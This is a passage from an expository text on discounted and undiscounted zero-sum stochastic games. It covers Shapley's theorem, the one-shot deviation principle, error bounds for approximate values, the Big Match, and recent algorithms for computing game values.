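Feng and Guo also allow infinitely many states and rewards without an upper limit. The largest difference between two lists of estimates may then be infinite, which rules out the ordinary contraction argument, so they divide the difference in each state by a function that grows at least as fast as the rewards. If this function grows by a factor of at most m per stage on average, and ᾱ is the upper limit of the discount factors, the operator multiplies the largest of these ratios by at most ᾱm. The proof works if ᾱm is below 1, meaning that discounting more than offsets the growth. The resulting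 equilibrium is still stationary, with each player's action and decision to stop depending only on the current state.

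## Why deviating alone does not help in a stochastic game

In a matrix game, a player who deviates alone can only choose a different mixture of actions. A stochastic game allows more elaborate deviations. For example, Player 1 could change his mixture whenever he has just paid a toll, or run as soon as Player 2 has waited three times. By Shapley's theorem, no such plan earns Player 1 more than V\*(s) from state s as long as Player 2 keeps to her equilibrium strategy.

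### How the values cancel

In each state, Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an optimal mixture for the matrix game built with V\*. Against that mixture, no row earns more than the value of the matrix, which is V\*(s). So whatever action a Player 1 takes in state s,

E[r(s, a, b) + γV\*(s′)] ≤ V\*(s)

where the average is over her action b and the next state s′. His reward now, plus the discounted value of the state he moves to, is at most the value of the state he is in.

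Now let Player 1 use any strategy at all. After each history he takes some action, perhaps at random. The inequality holds for every action, so it also holds for any mixture of them, and the history doesn't matter because the right side depends only on the current state. Averaging over all the histories that could lead to stage t, and multiplying by γᵗ, gives

γᵗE[rₜ] ≤ γᵗE[V\*(sₜ)] − γᵗ⁺¹E[V\*(sₜ₊₁)]

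The term subtracted at stage t is the same as the term added at stage t + 1. When we add up the first n stages, all the terms in between cancel, and Player 1's expected reward from those stages is at most

V\*(s₀) − γⁿE[V\*(sₙ)]

The values are bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, and Player 1's total is at most V\*(s₀). The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Player 2 can't bring the total below V\*(s₀) while Player 1 keeps to his strategy. Sorin proves Shapley's theorem this way.

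The hide-or-run game with γ = 3/4 shows the cancellation at work. Player 2 waits with probability 2/3, and the value is 2/3. Suppose Player 1 deviates by hiding twice and then running:

| Stage | Action | Expected discounted reward | Expected discounted value of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hide | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Hide | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Run | 1/6 | 0 |

He starts with a position worth 2/3. At each stage he receives part of that value as reward and the rest remains, so his rewards add up to 2/3. In this game both of his actions are equally good against her mixture, so he loses nothing by deviating. In other games, he may take an action that earns less than V\*(s) against her mixture. He then loses the difference and cannot recover it later.

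The argument depends on the last term shrinking to zero. Without discounting, the hide-or-run position has value 1, and always hiding passes the one-stage check. If Player 2 throws, Player 1 wins 1, and if she waits, he is still in a position worth 1. But *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* points out that she can wait forever if he always hides. He then never gets home and receives no reward, even though his position is still worth 1 at every stage.

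### A decision problem for one player

We can also see that elaborate deviations don't help by treating Player 2's choices as chance. If she keeps to a stationary strategy, Player 1 faces a Markov decision process, in which each of his actions in a given state has an average reward and gives each next state a fixed probability. We find these numbers by averaging the original rewards and transition probabilities over her actions.

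Suppose Player 2 waits half the time in the hide-or-run game. Running gives Player 1 an average payoff of 1/2 and ends play. Hiding also gives him an average of 1/2, but half the time it lets him try again. So hiding is better, and because he faces the same choice at every stage, he should hide every time.

David Blackwell proved that this works in general. In every finite Markov decision process with γ below 1, some pure stationary strategy is optimal from every starting state, even compared with strategies that use the whole history. Neyman gives a proof that follows Shapley's. Each state's matrix now has only one column, so its value is simply its largest entry, and the operator becomes

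(TW)(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)W(s′)}

This map is still a contraction, so it has a single fixed point W. Suppose the player takes an action that attains the maximum in each state. The stage-by-stage inequality is then an equality, and adding up the stages shows that this strategy earns exactly W(s). The same sum shows that any other strategy earns at most W(s). The player has no reason to randomize, because nobody is trying to predict what he will do.

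To find the best deviation from a stationary pair, we therefore need to consider only the finitely many pure stationary strategies. Against a stationary opponent in repeated M, for example, the better of always playing Row 1 and always playing Row 2 does at least as well as any plan that uses the history.

In the hide-or-run game, too, only two deviations by Player 1 need checking. Against Player 2's equilibrium strategy, always running earns him 2/3 at once, and always hiding earns 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …, which is also 2/3. If Player 1 plays his equilibrium strategy, hiding with probability 2/3, Player 2 loses 2/3 whether she always throws or always waits. These four calculations confirm that neither player can gain from any kind of unilateral deviation, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

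If the opponent's strategy isn't stationary, a player's best response may have to be non-stationary too. Suppose that in repeated M, with γ = 3/4, Player 2 starts with Column 1 and alternates between her columns. Player 1 can alternate too and win 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, for a total of about 6.29. His best stationary strategy, playing Row 1 every time, earns about 2.86. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, note that if the opponent's strategy depends only on the state and the stage number, so does some best response.

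### Testing one action at a time

If there are many states, even the pure stationary strategies are too many to check one by one, but it is enough to test changes of a single action.

Take any stationary pair and find its totals V from the linear equations V = r + γPV. For each state s and each action a of Player 1, calculate what he would get by taking that action once and then going back to his strategy:

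Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, b) + γV(s′)]

If Q(s, a) is never greater than V(s), then V satisfies the same inequality as V\* in the first proof, and adding up the stages shows that no strategy earns Player 1 more than V(s) from any state. If Q(s, a) is greater than V(s) for some state and action, taking that action once is a profitable deviation when play starts in s. The test for Player 2 is the same, except that we look for actions that lower the total. With 20 states and two actions per player in each, the test takes 80 comparisons.

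Economists call this result the one-shot deviation principle, and it is the last step in Farina's existence proof. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) uses it to treat a multi-stage game as a set of one-stage games, in which each player's payoff includes what that player would earn later under the proposed strategies.

One can also prove the principle by working backward. If a plan with infinitely many changes gains something, so does a plan that follows it for a large number of stages and then returns to the original strategy, because the later stages have so little weight. If no single change is ever profitable, Player 1 loses nothing by undoing the changes at the last stage where this shorter plan deviates. He can then undo those at the stage before, and so on until he is back at his original strategy. But he would still have the gain,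 which is impossible.

This proof requires the distant future to matter little, which discounting ensures. Suppose there is no discounting and a man wins a prize only if he keeps a secret forever. His strategy is, each day, to tell it if he has not already done so. Delaying by any finite number of days wins him nothing, so his strategy passes the one-step test, although he would win the prize by never telling.

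### Why short-sighted play fails

If the players of the hide-or-run game look only at the immediate rewards, they see this matrix:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | 1 |
| Run | 1 | 0 |

In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2. If they do this at every stage, with γ = 3/4, Player 1's total is 8/13, or about 0.615. This is not an equilibrium of the stochastic game because it fails the one-step test. Player 1 can raise the total to 19/26, or about 0.731, by hiding once and then returning to the even mixture.

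The gain from a single change shows that a better strategy exists, but not how much better it is. Player 1 gains 3/26 by hiding once. If he always hides, he gains another 3/26 at every later stage he reaches. Each stage has 3/8 of the weight of the one before, because play continues half the time and γ is 3/4. His full gain is (3/26)/(1 − 3/8), or about 0.185, which raises his total to 0.8. Player 2's best deviation is to throw every time, which lowers player 1's total from 0.615 to 0.5. The equilibrium gap is the sum of the two players' gains, 0.3.

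The short-sighted players undervalue hiding. If Player 1 hides while Player 2 waits, Player 1 gets no reward but can try again, and in equilibrium that second chance is worth 1/2 to him. Player 2 therefore has to throw less often to keep Player 1 from always hiding, since Player 1 wins if Player 2 throws while he is hidden.

If Player 1 tosses a fair coin at every stage, he still gets 2/3 on average against Player 2's equilibrium strategy of waiting with probability 2/3. This strategy of his is a mistake because it guarantees him only 1/2, but he finds this out only if she starts throwing every time.

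The toll gate increases the losses from short-sighted play. If both players ignore the toll and show heads with probability 2/5, as in M, Player 1's total from M is 2/7, or about 0.29. Heads and tails give Player 2 the same expected payoff at the current stage, but only heads can send Player 1 to the gate. By always showing heads, she reduces his total to −4/13, or about −0.31. Player 1's expected payoff at the current stage is also the same for heads and tails, but if he alone deviates by always showing tails, he avoids the gate and raises his total to 4/5. His totals under these two deviations differ by about 1.11, more than five times the game's value of 0.20.

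Short-sighted play is an equilibrium if the players' actions don't affect the next state. Future payoffs then add the same amount to every cell of the matrix, so comparisons between strategies don't change. This is why the players of repeated M can treat each stage as a separate game.

### States that play never reaches

A pair of strategies can be an equilibrium from one starting state but not from another. Suppose Player 1 starts at a desk, where he can take one unit and end the game or walk into a room. In the room, the players play M once and the game ends. Player 2 has no choice at the desk. With γ = 3/4, the room is worth only (3/4)(1/5) = 0.15 to Player 1 at the desk, so he should take the unit.

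Now suppose that Player 1 takes the unit at the desk but would play Row 1 in the room, and that Player 2 would play Column 2 there. Neither player can gain by deviating when the game starts at the desk. If Player 1 walked into the room and played Row 2, he would win one unit a stage later, which is worth only 3/4 of a unit now. Player 2 can't make the game reach the room. When the game starts in the room, however, Player 1 loses one unit with Row 1 and would win one with Row 2, so the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium there.

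Play that starts at the desk never reaches the room, so Player 1's plan for the room can be as bad as he likes without upsetting the equilibrium from the desk. Player 2's plan for the room still matters because it must keep him from gaining by entering. If she always played Column 1 there, he could enter and win 2, which is worth 1.5 at the desk. The pair is an equilibrium from the desk only if she plays Column 1 in the room with probability at most 7/9.

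For the same reason, the one-step test can miss a profitable deviation if we run it only in the states that play visits. Suppose he would play Row 2 in the room and she would play Column 1. If he walked in and then followed his plan, he would lose one unit, so no single change at the desk is profitable. But if he changed both actions, walking in and playing Row 1, he would gain half a unit. We find this deviation only if we also apply the test in the room.

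*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every state. A stationary pair that passes the one-step test in every state meets this requirement, as does the pair that Shapley constructed. Daskalakis and colleagues distinguish it from a weaker condition, which requires only that no player can gain on average by deviating when the starting state is drawn at random. If every state has a positive chance of being drawn, the two conditions are equivalent for exact equilibria, because a player's best possible gain from each state is never negative, so the average can be zero only if every one of these gains is zero.

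For approximate equilibria, limiting the average gain from deviating can be a much weaker condition than limiting the gain in every state. If play starts in one state with probability 1/100, a player could gain one unit by deviating there and still gain only 0.01 on average. A strategy that is good on average may therefore be poor in a rare state, which matters if an opponent's mistake or an unusual event leads there.

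### Acting on inexact values

In a large game, the players may have only estimates of the values. Suppose that every estimate V(s) is within δ of V\*(s), and that Player 1 uses the mixtures that are optimal for the matrices built with V. We can bound his resulting loss in three steps.

1. Each entry of the estimated matrix differs from the true entry by at most γδ, because the estimates enter only through the discounted future. The value of the estimated matrix is therefore at least V\*(s) − γδ, and his mixture guarantees him that much in the estimated matrix.
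2. In the true matrix, each column's average can be lower by another γδ. His mixture therefore guarantees him at least V\*(s) − 2γδ there.
3. When we add up the stages, the values cancel as before, but he may lose 2γδ at every stage. The discounted sum of these losses is 2γδ(1 + γ + γ² + …).

His strategy therefore guarantees him at least

V\*(s) − 2γδ/(1 − γ)

from every state. With γ = 3/4, he loses at most six times the error in the values, and with γ = 0.99 at most 198 times.

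After four steps of value iteration in the hide-or-run game, the estimate is 0.661, about 0.0055 too low. The formula's upper bound on the loss is then 0.033. If Player 1 acts on this estimate, he hides with probability 0.665, which guarantees him 0.665, so his actual loss is only about 0.002. Short-sighted play is the same as acting on an estimate of zero. The error is then 2/3 and the bound is 4, which is uninformative because he can't lose more than 1 in this game. The actual loss in his guarantee is 1/6.

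However, some games reach the limit even with one player. Suppose that Player 1 can stay in a room for a fee of 0.15 per stage or leave for free, after which nothing happens. Both states are worth 0, since he can leave at once. Now suppose he thinks that being in the room is worth 0.1 and being outside is worth −0.1. With γ = 3/4, staying appears to be worth −0.15 + 0.075 = −0.075, the same as leaving. He may therefore stay at every stage and pay a discounted total of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, which is six times the error of 0.1. If the fee were slightly smaller, he would strictly prefer to stay.

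Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove the bound for a single player by looking at the state where the loss is largest. The loss there is at most 2γδ plus γ times itself, which gives the same formula. They also show that if the player's estimates of the rewards are wrong by up to α, the bound rises by 2α/(1 − γ), which is 8α when γ = 3/4.

These formulas are hard to use directly, because a player who doesn't know V\* doesn't know δ either. But he can apply the Shapley operator once and see how much the estimates change. If none changes by more than β, then δ is at most β/(1 − γ). The maximum loss is then 2γβ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800β when γ is 0.99.

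Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give a much better limit on player 1's loss in games with simultaneous moves. His mixtures guarantee him at least V(s) − β at each stage if the future is worth V, so they guarantee him at least V(s) − β/(1 − γ) in total. The true value is at most V(s) + β/(1 − γ), so he loses at most 2β/(1 − γ), or 200β when γ is 0.99. Lagoudakis and Parr add that this limit can be multiplied by γ, which lowers it to 198β. But they call such results "more motivational than practical", because nobody can calculate β for a game with very many states.

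Looking further ahead reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining search with a neural network, to games with simultaneous moves. The adapted program searches a few stages ahead and uses learned values for the positions where the search stops. Becker and Sunberg prove that even a shallow search reduces the errors in those values. If a player solves the next D stages exactly before using the estimates, the limit on his loss becomes 2γᴰδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 3/4, looking five stages ahead instead of one reduces this limit from 6δ to about 1.9δ. Solving the stages only approximately adds further errors.

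Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in the discounted total doesn't always mean a player has nearly succeeded. If the only reward is one unit for reaching a goal 20 stages away, and γ is 3/4, that reward is worth about 0.003 at the start, so a strategy that never reaches the goal is within about 0.003 of optimal.

### Certifying a guarantee

It is also possible to verify what a strategy guarantees without knowing the value of the game or how anyone found the strategy. Suppose that somebody proposes a stationary strategy for Player 1 and a number L(s) for each state, and says that the strategy guarantees at least L(s) from there. To check this, test the following inequality for every state s and every action b of Player 2:

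L(s) ≤ E[r(s, a, b) + γL(s′)]

where the average is over his action a and the next state. If all the inequalities hold, adding up the stages makes the numbers L cancel, just as V\* did, and Player 1's total is at least L(s) whatever Player 2 does. For a strategy of Player 2, a list of upper limits U(s) has to satisfy the reverse inequalities for each of Player 1's actions.

In the hide-or-run game with γ = 3/4, suppose Player 1 hides with probability 0.65 and L is 0.65. If Player 2 throws, Player 1 gets 0.65. If she waits, he gets 0.35 from running and 0.65 × (3/4) × 0.65 from hiding, about 0.667 in total. Both numbers are at least 0.65, so his strategy guarantees him at least 0.65. Now suppose Player 2 waits with probability 0.65 and U is 0.69. If Player 1 runs, he gets 0.65. If he hides, he gets 0.35 + 0.65 × (3/4) × 0.69, or about 0.686. Neither exceeds 0.69, so her strategy holds him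 to at most 0.69. The value must therefore lie between 0.65 and 0.69, and each strategy is within 0.04 of optimal.

The numbers for different states have to fit together. Suppose Player 1 uses his equilibrium strategy in the toll-gate game, and we propose 0.2 for M and −10 for the gate. Both are true lower limits, since the strategy guarantees about 0.202 and −0.849. But the check in M fails because it allows for a loss of 10 units on every visit to the gate. If we replace −10 with −0.85, the check succeeds. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that a proposed guarantee is false. But every stationary strategy has a list that passes, because its exact guarantees satisfy the inequalities, with equality for Player 2's best reply in each state.

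*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) uses certificates of this kind to study how hard it is to approximate the value of a game. Each certificate contains a stationary strategy for each player, with lower and upper limits on what that strategy secures. Each strategy's limits differ by at most ε/2 in every state, and the two players' ranges overlap. Together, these conditions place the value within a range no longer than ε and show that each strategy is within ε of optimal.

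Asadi and Chatterjee prove that the limits are correct by applying the one-player operator repeatedly, instead of adding up the stages. If one application doesn't lower any number in a list, no later application does either. The numbers converge to the true guarantees, so no number in the original list can be above its guarantee. A checker therefore needs to apply the operator only once to each list. Other researchers have used similar limits to decide when to stop value iteration, since the distance between the lower and upper limits bounds the remaining error.

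## What changes as the discount factor approaches one

### Hide-or-run for a patient player

In the hide-or-run game, a player with γ = 3/4 loses a quarter of his reward for each stage he spends behind the bush. With γ = 0.99 he loses only 1%, so he can afford to wait for Player 2 to throw. The value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is also his optimal probability of hiding:

| γ | Value | Probability of running |
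|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.99 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| 0.9999 | 100/101 | 1/101 |
| 0.999999 | 1000/1001 | 1/1001 |

As γ approaches 1, the value approaches 1 and the probability of running approaches 0.

Without discounting, Player 1 gets 1 if he ever gets home and 0 otherwise. If he runs with a small probability ε > 0 at every stage, play ends with probability 1, because running ends it whatever she does. He loses only if he runs at the stage when she throws. She throws at most once, without seeing his choice, so this happens with probability at most ε. His strategy therefore guarantees 1 − ε, and since he can make ε as small as he likes, the value is 1.

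However, no strategy guarantees Player 1 exactly 1. If he never runs, Player 2 can wait forever, and he gets 0. Otherwise, there is a first stage at which he runs with some positive probability p. Player 2 can wait until that stage and then throw. He will still be there, because he hid at every earlier stage, so she hits him with probability p. The strategy therefore guarantees at most 1 − p.

The undiscounted game has no Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy has to attain the player's best guarantee and Player 1 can only approach his. But it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. If Player 1 runs with probability ε at every stage, his expected payoff is between 1 − ε and 1 whatever Player 2 does, so neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The two players' best guarantees are both 1 in this game, whereas in Wald's game, where the higher number wins, they are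 2 apart.

Asadi and Chatterjee cite Hugh Everett's 1957 result that in every finite game where Player 1 tries to reach a target and Player 2 tries to stop him, both players have stationary strategies within ε of optimal, for any positive ε. Later authors showed that Player 2 also has an exactly optimal stationary strategy.

### Long-run averages

When an undiscounted total would be infinite, one can use the long-run average instead:

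lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁)/k as k grows

The lim inf, or limit inferior, is the lowest level that the averages keep returning to. The definition uses it because the averages may never converge. If Player 1 receives 1 for one stage, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, his average eventually swings between about 2/3 and 1/3, so the lim inf is 1/3. Using the highest such level instead would not change the value of any finite game.

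Payoffs in any finite number of stages don't affect the long-run average. A player who loses a million units at the start and then receives one unit per stage has a long-run average of 1. A single reward for getting home would therefore not change Player 1's average. If he instead receives one unit per stage forever after getting home, his long-run average is 1 when he gets home and 0 when he doesn't, as in the undiscounted hide-or-run game.

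### The Big Match

In hide-or-run, Player 1 can at least get close to the value with a stationary strategy. Dean Gillette described a game in 1957 in which he can't. At each stage of the Big Match, Player 1 continues or stops while Player 2 picks a column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1, and they play again | 0, and they play again |
| Stop | 0 now and at every later stage | 1 now and at every later stage |

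With discounting, this is a game of the kind Shapley solved. If we multiply totals by 1 − γ to turn them into averages, its value is 1/2 for every γ. Player 2 picks each column half the time, and Player 1 stops with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/5 for γ = 3/4 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99.

For the long-run average, Player 2 can still keep Player 1's expected payoff at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. If he never stops, he wins half the stages, and if he stops, he is equally likely to get 1 forever or 0 forever. But none of his stationary strategies now guarantees him more than 0. If he stops with any positive probability at each stage, she can always play Column 1, and he eventually stops and gets 0 forever. If he never stops, she can always play Column 2, and he gets 0 at every stage.

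Whether he could do better remained unclear for a decade. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that he can get as close to 1/2 as he likes by keeping a counter, m. For example, the counter might start at 10, going up by one whenever she plays Column 1 and down by one whenever she plays Column 2. At each stage he stops with probability 1/m², which is 1/100 at first, 1/121 after one Column 1, and 1/81 after one Column 2. If the counter falls to 1, he stops for certain.

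To see what this guarantees, let f(m) = (m − 1)/(2m). If she plays Column 1, he either stops and gets 0, or continues with the counter at m + 1. If she plays Column 2, he either stops and gets 1, or continues with the counter at m − 1. For any m above 1, a little algebra gives

Column 1: (1 − 1/m²) f(m + 1) = f(m)

Column 2: 1/m² + (1 − 1/m²) f(m − 1) = f(m)

At m = 1 he stops and gets at least 0, which is f(1). So if we replace f(m) with his actual payoff of 0 or 1 once he stops, it never falls on average, whatever she does. If he never stops, the counter never reaches 1, so Column 2 never gets more than eight plays ahead of Column 1. His long-run average payoff is then at least 1/2, while f is always below 1/2. His expected payoff is therefore at least f(10) = 0.45. Starting the counter at 100 raises the guarantee to 0.495.

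The strategy needs unbounded memory because the counter can climb without limit. Any limit, even a million, would make it fail, because Player 1 would then have a smallest positive probability of stopping. Player 2 could play Column 1 whenever Player 1 might stop and Column 2 whenever he certainly wouldn't. If Player 1 stopped, he would get 0 forever. If he never stopped, there could have been only finitely many stages at which he might have, and he would have received 0 at all the others. The same reply defeats any strategy that uses a fixed rule to choose among finitely many mixtures.

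Knowing the stage number doesn't help him either if he ignores her past choices. Suppose he fixes his probability of stopping at each stage in advance. She can find a stage so late that he has less than a 1% chance of stopping after it. She plays Column 1 until then and Column 2 from then on, which limits his payoff to at most 0.01.

No strategy guarantees him exactly 1/2. If his strategy never stops no matter which columns she plays, it guarantees him only 0. Otherwise, there is a shortest sequence of her columns after which he stops with a positive probability, p. She can play that sequence, then Column 1, and then choose her column by a fair coin toss at every later stage. This limits him to (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2. The Big Match therefore has ε-equilibria in long-run averages but no exact equilibrium.

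### Limits that hold for every finite game

In both games, the discounted values approach the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values, written as averages, converge as γ approaches 1 in every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game. The value of the average reward over n stages converges to the same limit as n grows.

The proof uses the fact that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities connect γ with the values and the optimal probabilities. A bounded quantity that depends on γ in this way can't oscillate forever. Close to γ = 1, it is a power series in 1 − γ, possibly with fractional powers. For hide-or-run the series is

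1 − √(1 − γ) + (1 − γ) − …

Although the discounted values converge as γ approaches one, the best mixtures for γ = 0.99 may be poor for γ = 0.9999, and in the Big Match any fixed probability of stopping guarantees a player nothing in the long run. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that, for every positive ε, each player has a single strategy that secures the limit of the discounted values to within ε, both in the long-run average and in every finite game that is long enough. A player can therefore do well in a very long game without knowing when it ends. The theorem also shows that the long-run average game always has a value, equal to that limit.

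In Mertens and Neyman's strategy, the player uses an optimal mixture for a discounted game at each stage, but raises the discount factor after good rewards and lowers it after bad ones, so he becomes more or less patient. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy does the same. When its counter is at m, Player 1 stops with probability 1/m², which is optimal in the discounted Big Match when 1 − γ = 1/(m² − 1). With the counter at 10, he therefore behaves as if γ were 98/99. If Player 2 then plays Column 1, which rewards Player 1, the counter rises to 11 and he behaves as if γ were 119/120. If Player 2 plays Column 2 instead, the counter falls to 9 and he behaves as if γ were 79/80.

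These theorems cover games with finitely many states and actions. Guillaume Vigeral showed in 2013 that they can fail if the players have infinitely many actions, even under the compactness and continuity conditions that guarantee a value for each γ. His game has four states, and its discounted values have no limit as γ approaches one.

A small example shows how values can keep oscillating. A low state pays 0 per stage and a high state pays 1. In the low state, Player 1 picks a number x from 0 to 1/2. Play moves to the high state with probability x, and the payoff stays at 0 forever with probability x². In the high state, Player 2 picks a number y. Play moves to the low state with probability y, and the payoff stays at 1 forever with probability y². A larger number gets a player out of the bad state sooner but increases the risk of getting stuck there. When γ is near 1, the best choice is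 about √(1 − γ). If both players can pick any number from 0 to 1/2, the game is symmetric and the values approach 1/2.

Suppose Player 2 can pick only 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When √(1 − γ) is close to one of these numbers, the restriction makes almost no difference to her and the values are near 1/2. But when √(1 − γ) is 1/8 or 1/32, her nearest choices are half or twice what they should be, and the values are near 5/9. As γ approaches 1, √(1 − γ) keeps passing through both kinds of number, so the values keep moving between about 1/2 and 5/9 and never converge.

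### Why value iteration slows down

A discount factor γ near 1 also makes the values harder to compute. Value iteration applies the Shapley operator repeatedly, and each step is guaranteed only to multiply the error by at most γ. For example, if a state pays one unit per step forever and totals are scaled to averages, its true value is 1. Starting from 0, the estimate after n steps is 1 − γⁿ, so halving the error takes about 0.69/(1 − γ) steps, or 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

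This is acceptable for any fixed γ, but computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can be written with about a hundred binary digits, but halving the error would then take about 9 × 10²⁹ steps. The number of steps can therefore grow exponentially with the number of digits in γ. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) note in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that such discount factors arise when several well-known games from software verification are converted into contraction problems, because the gap 1 − γ is then exponentially small in the size of the game.

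Without discounting, the Shapley operator for hide-or-run turns an estimate v into 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching n/(n + 1) after n steps. Getting within 1/1000 of the limit, 1, takes 999 steps, and each further decimal digit takes about ten times as many.

### A box that shrinks around the values

Bisection is much faster when only one value is unknown. In hide-or-run with γ = 0.99, applying the operator to the estimate 1/2 gives about 0.664, so the value must be above 1/2. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval finds the value to within a millionth in about 20 steps, however close γ is to 1.

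With several states, the direction in which the operator moves an estimate can be misleading. Suppose one state leads to a second, which leads only to itself, and neither gives any payoff, so both are worth 0. If their estimates are 0.2 and 0.8 and γ is 3/4, the operator raises the first to 0.6, away from its true value, and lowers the second to 0.6. The direction is reliable only for the state with the largest error. The operator leaves every estimate with an error of at most γ times the largest one, so it must move that state's estimate toward its true value. But we can't tell from the estimates alone which state that is.

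Chen and colleagues had shown earlier that an algorithm can find an approximate fixed point with few applications of the operator, roughly the number of states times the number of digits of accuracy. However, choosing the points at which to apply it took exponential time. In their 2026 article, they split the states into two groups and run a search for one group inside a search for the other. Feodorov and Haslebacher used this idea to develop the first algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

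*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates the values of the states in a number of rounds that does not depend on γ. The symbol ℓ∞ means that the distance between two lists of values is their largest difference in any state, as in Shapley's proof. The algorithm scales the values to lie between 0 and 1, so the values of d states form a point in a d-dimensional cube. It keeps a cube with sides of length D that contains this point. In each round, for every state, it moves one of the two faces that bound that state's value inward by D/8, so the sides shrink to 7/8 of their length. About 104 rounds shrink them to a millionth of their original length.

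The algorithm has to choose faces that it can move without cutting off the true values. If a state's value lies within D/8 of one face, the algorithm has to move the opposite face. Otherwise, it can move either one. So it needs only a "low" or "high" label for each state, and the label has to be correct only when the value is near a face.

Soleymani and Farina obtain these labels in two stages. They first compute weak labels, which are reliable only when a value is extremely close to a face. They divide the states into those where the box is narrower and those where it is wider. They fix one group's estimates at the center of the box while solving the smaller problem for the other group, then swap the groups. They split the smaller problems the same way, so the recursion goes only about log₂ d levels deep. In the second stage, they combine many weak labels by majority vote, using boosting,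 a machine-learning technique for turning weak predictors into a strong one. The resulting labels are reliable within D/8 of a face.

For accuracy ε, the running time is at most

(log 1/((1 − γ)ε)) raised to the power C log² d

where C is a constant. The discount factor now enters only through a logarithm, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write 1 − γ. Such a running time is quasipolynomial, because the exponent isn't fixed but grows only like a power of the logarithm of the size. With a million states, log² d is about 400, using logarithms to base 2. The exponent in Feodorov and Haslebacher's bound grows like √d log d, which is about 20,000. The algorithm applies to any contraction of this kind, so it approximates the values of discounted games with simultaneous moves.

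### Polynomial time

Soleymani and Farina described finding a fully polynomial algorithm for such contractions as a central open problem. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) soon gave one. It adapts a new search method from a linear programming preprint, which OpenAI released on November 24, 2026, to find approximate fixed points. For a contraction, the algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states, the number of digits of accuracy, and the number of digits in 1 − γ.

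Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that an algorithm of this kind would approximate the values of Shapley's simultaneous-move games in polynomial time. Neither paper combines the two results, but the only missing step is that applying the Shapley operator once takes a single linear program per state. These discounted games therefore have a polynomial-time approximation even when γ is extremely close to 1. The approximate values also give nearly optimal stationary strategies, because acting on values with error δ loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). For γ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, computing the values to about a hundred extra binary digits is enough.

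The new search also uses only whether the operator raises or lowers each estimate, and it needs that direction to be right only for the state with the largest error. It keeps a pool of weighted guesses, each about the values of a few states. A guess gains weight when the observed directions support it and loses weight when they contradict it, but the total weight never increases. If the final estimates were wrong, the correct guesses would by then weigh more than the whole pool did at the start, which is impossible. The pool is too large to list, so the algorithm stores guesses with the same history as a group.

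### When the players take turns

Simultaneous moves make the exact value harder to write down, since even the hide-or-run game can have an irrational value. In a turn-based (perfect-information) game, both players have pure stationary optimal strategies, so the values are rational when the game's data are rational. A sufficiently accurate approximation therefore determines the exact values.

The standard example is the simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. One player tries to reach a target, the other tries to prevent it, and chance decides the next move at some positions. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that a polynomial-time method for these games would also give one for turn-based games with discounted or long-run average rewards, and vice versa. For more than three decades, nobody found such a method. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick showed that policy iteration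 solves discounted turn-based games in polynomial time when γ is fixed, but their bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ).

By early October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an internal OpenAI model produced, included quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of turn-based game. Soleymani and Farina gave another quasipolynomial algorithm, which doesn't depend on the special structure of games. On November 28, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in any zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. Asadi and Chatterjee, also writing in November, still listed this as a major open problem.

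The main theorem in Lu and colleagues' paper instead concerns turn-based games with long-run average rewards. It bounds the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve them, regardless of the size of the rewards and probabilities. For a game of size N with k random positions, the bound is N raised to a power proportional to 2ᵏ, which is polynomial in N only when k is fixed.

The algorithm removes the random positions one at a time. It replaces a random position with an ending that has an unknown payoff x, and solves the simpler game. It then compares x with what the original random position would be worth, given the values in that simpler game. As x rises, this worth rises more slowly than x, so the two are equal for exactly one x, which is the position's value.

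### Long-run averages with simultaneous moves

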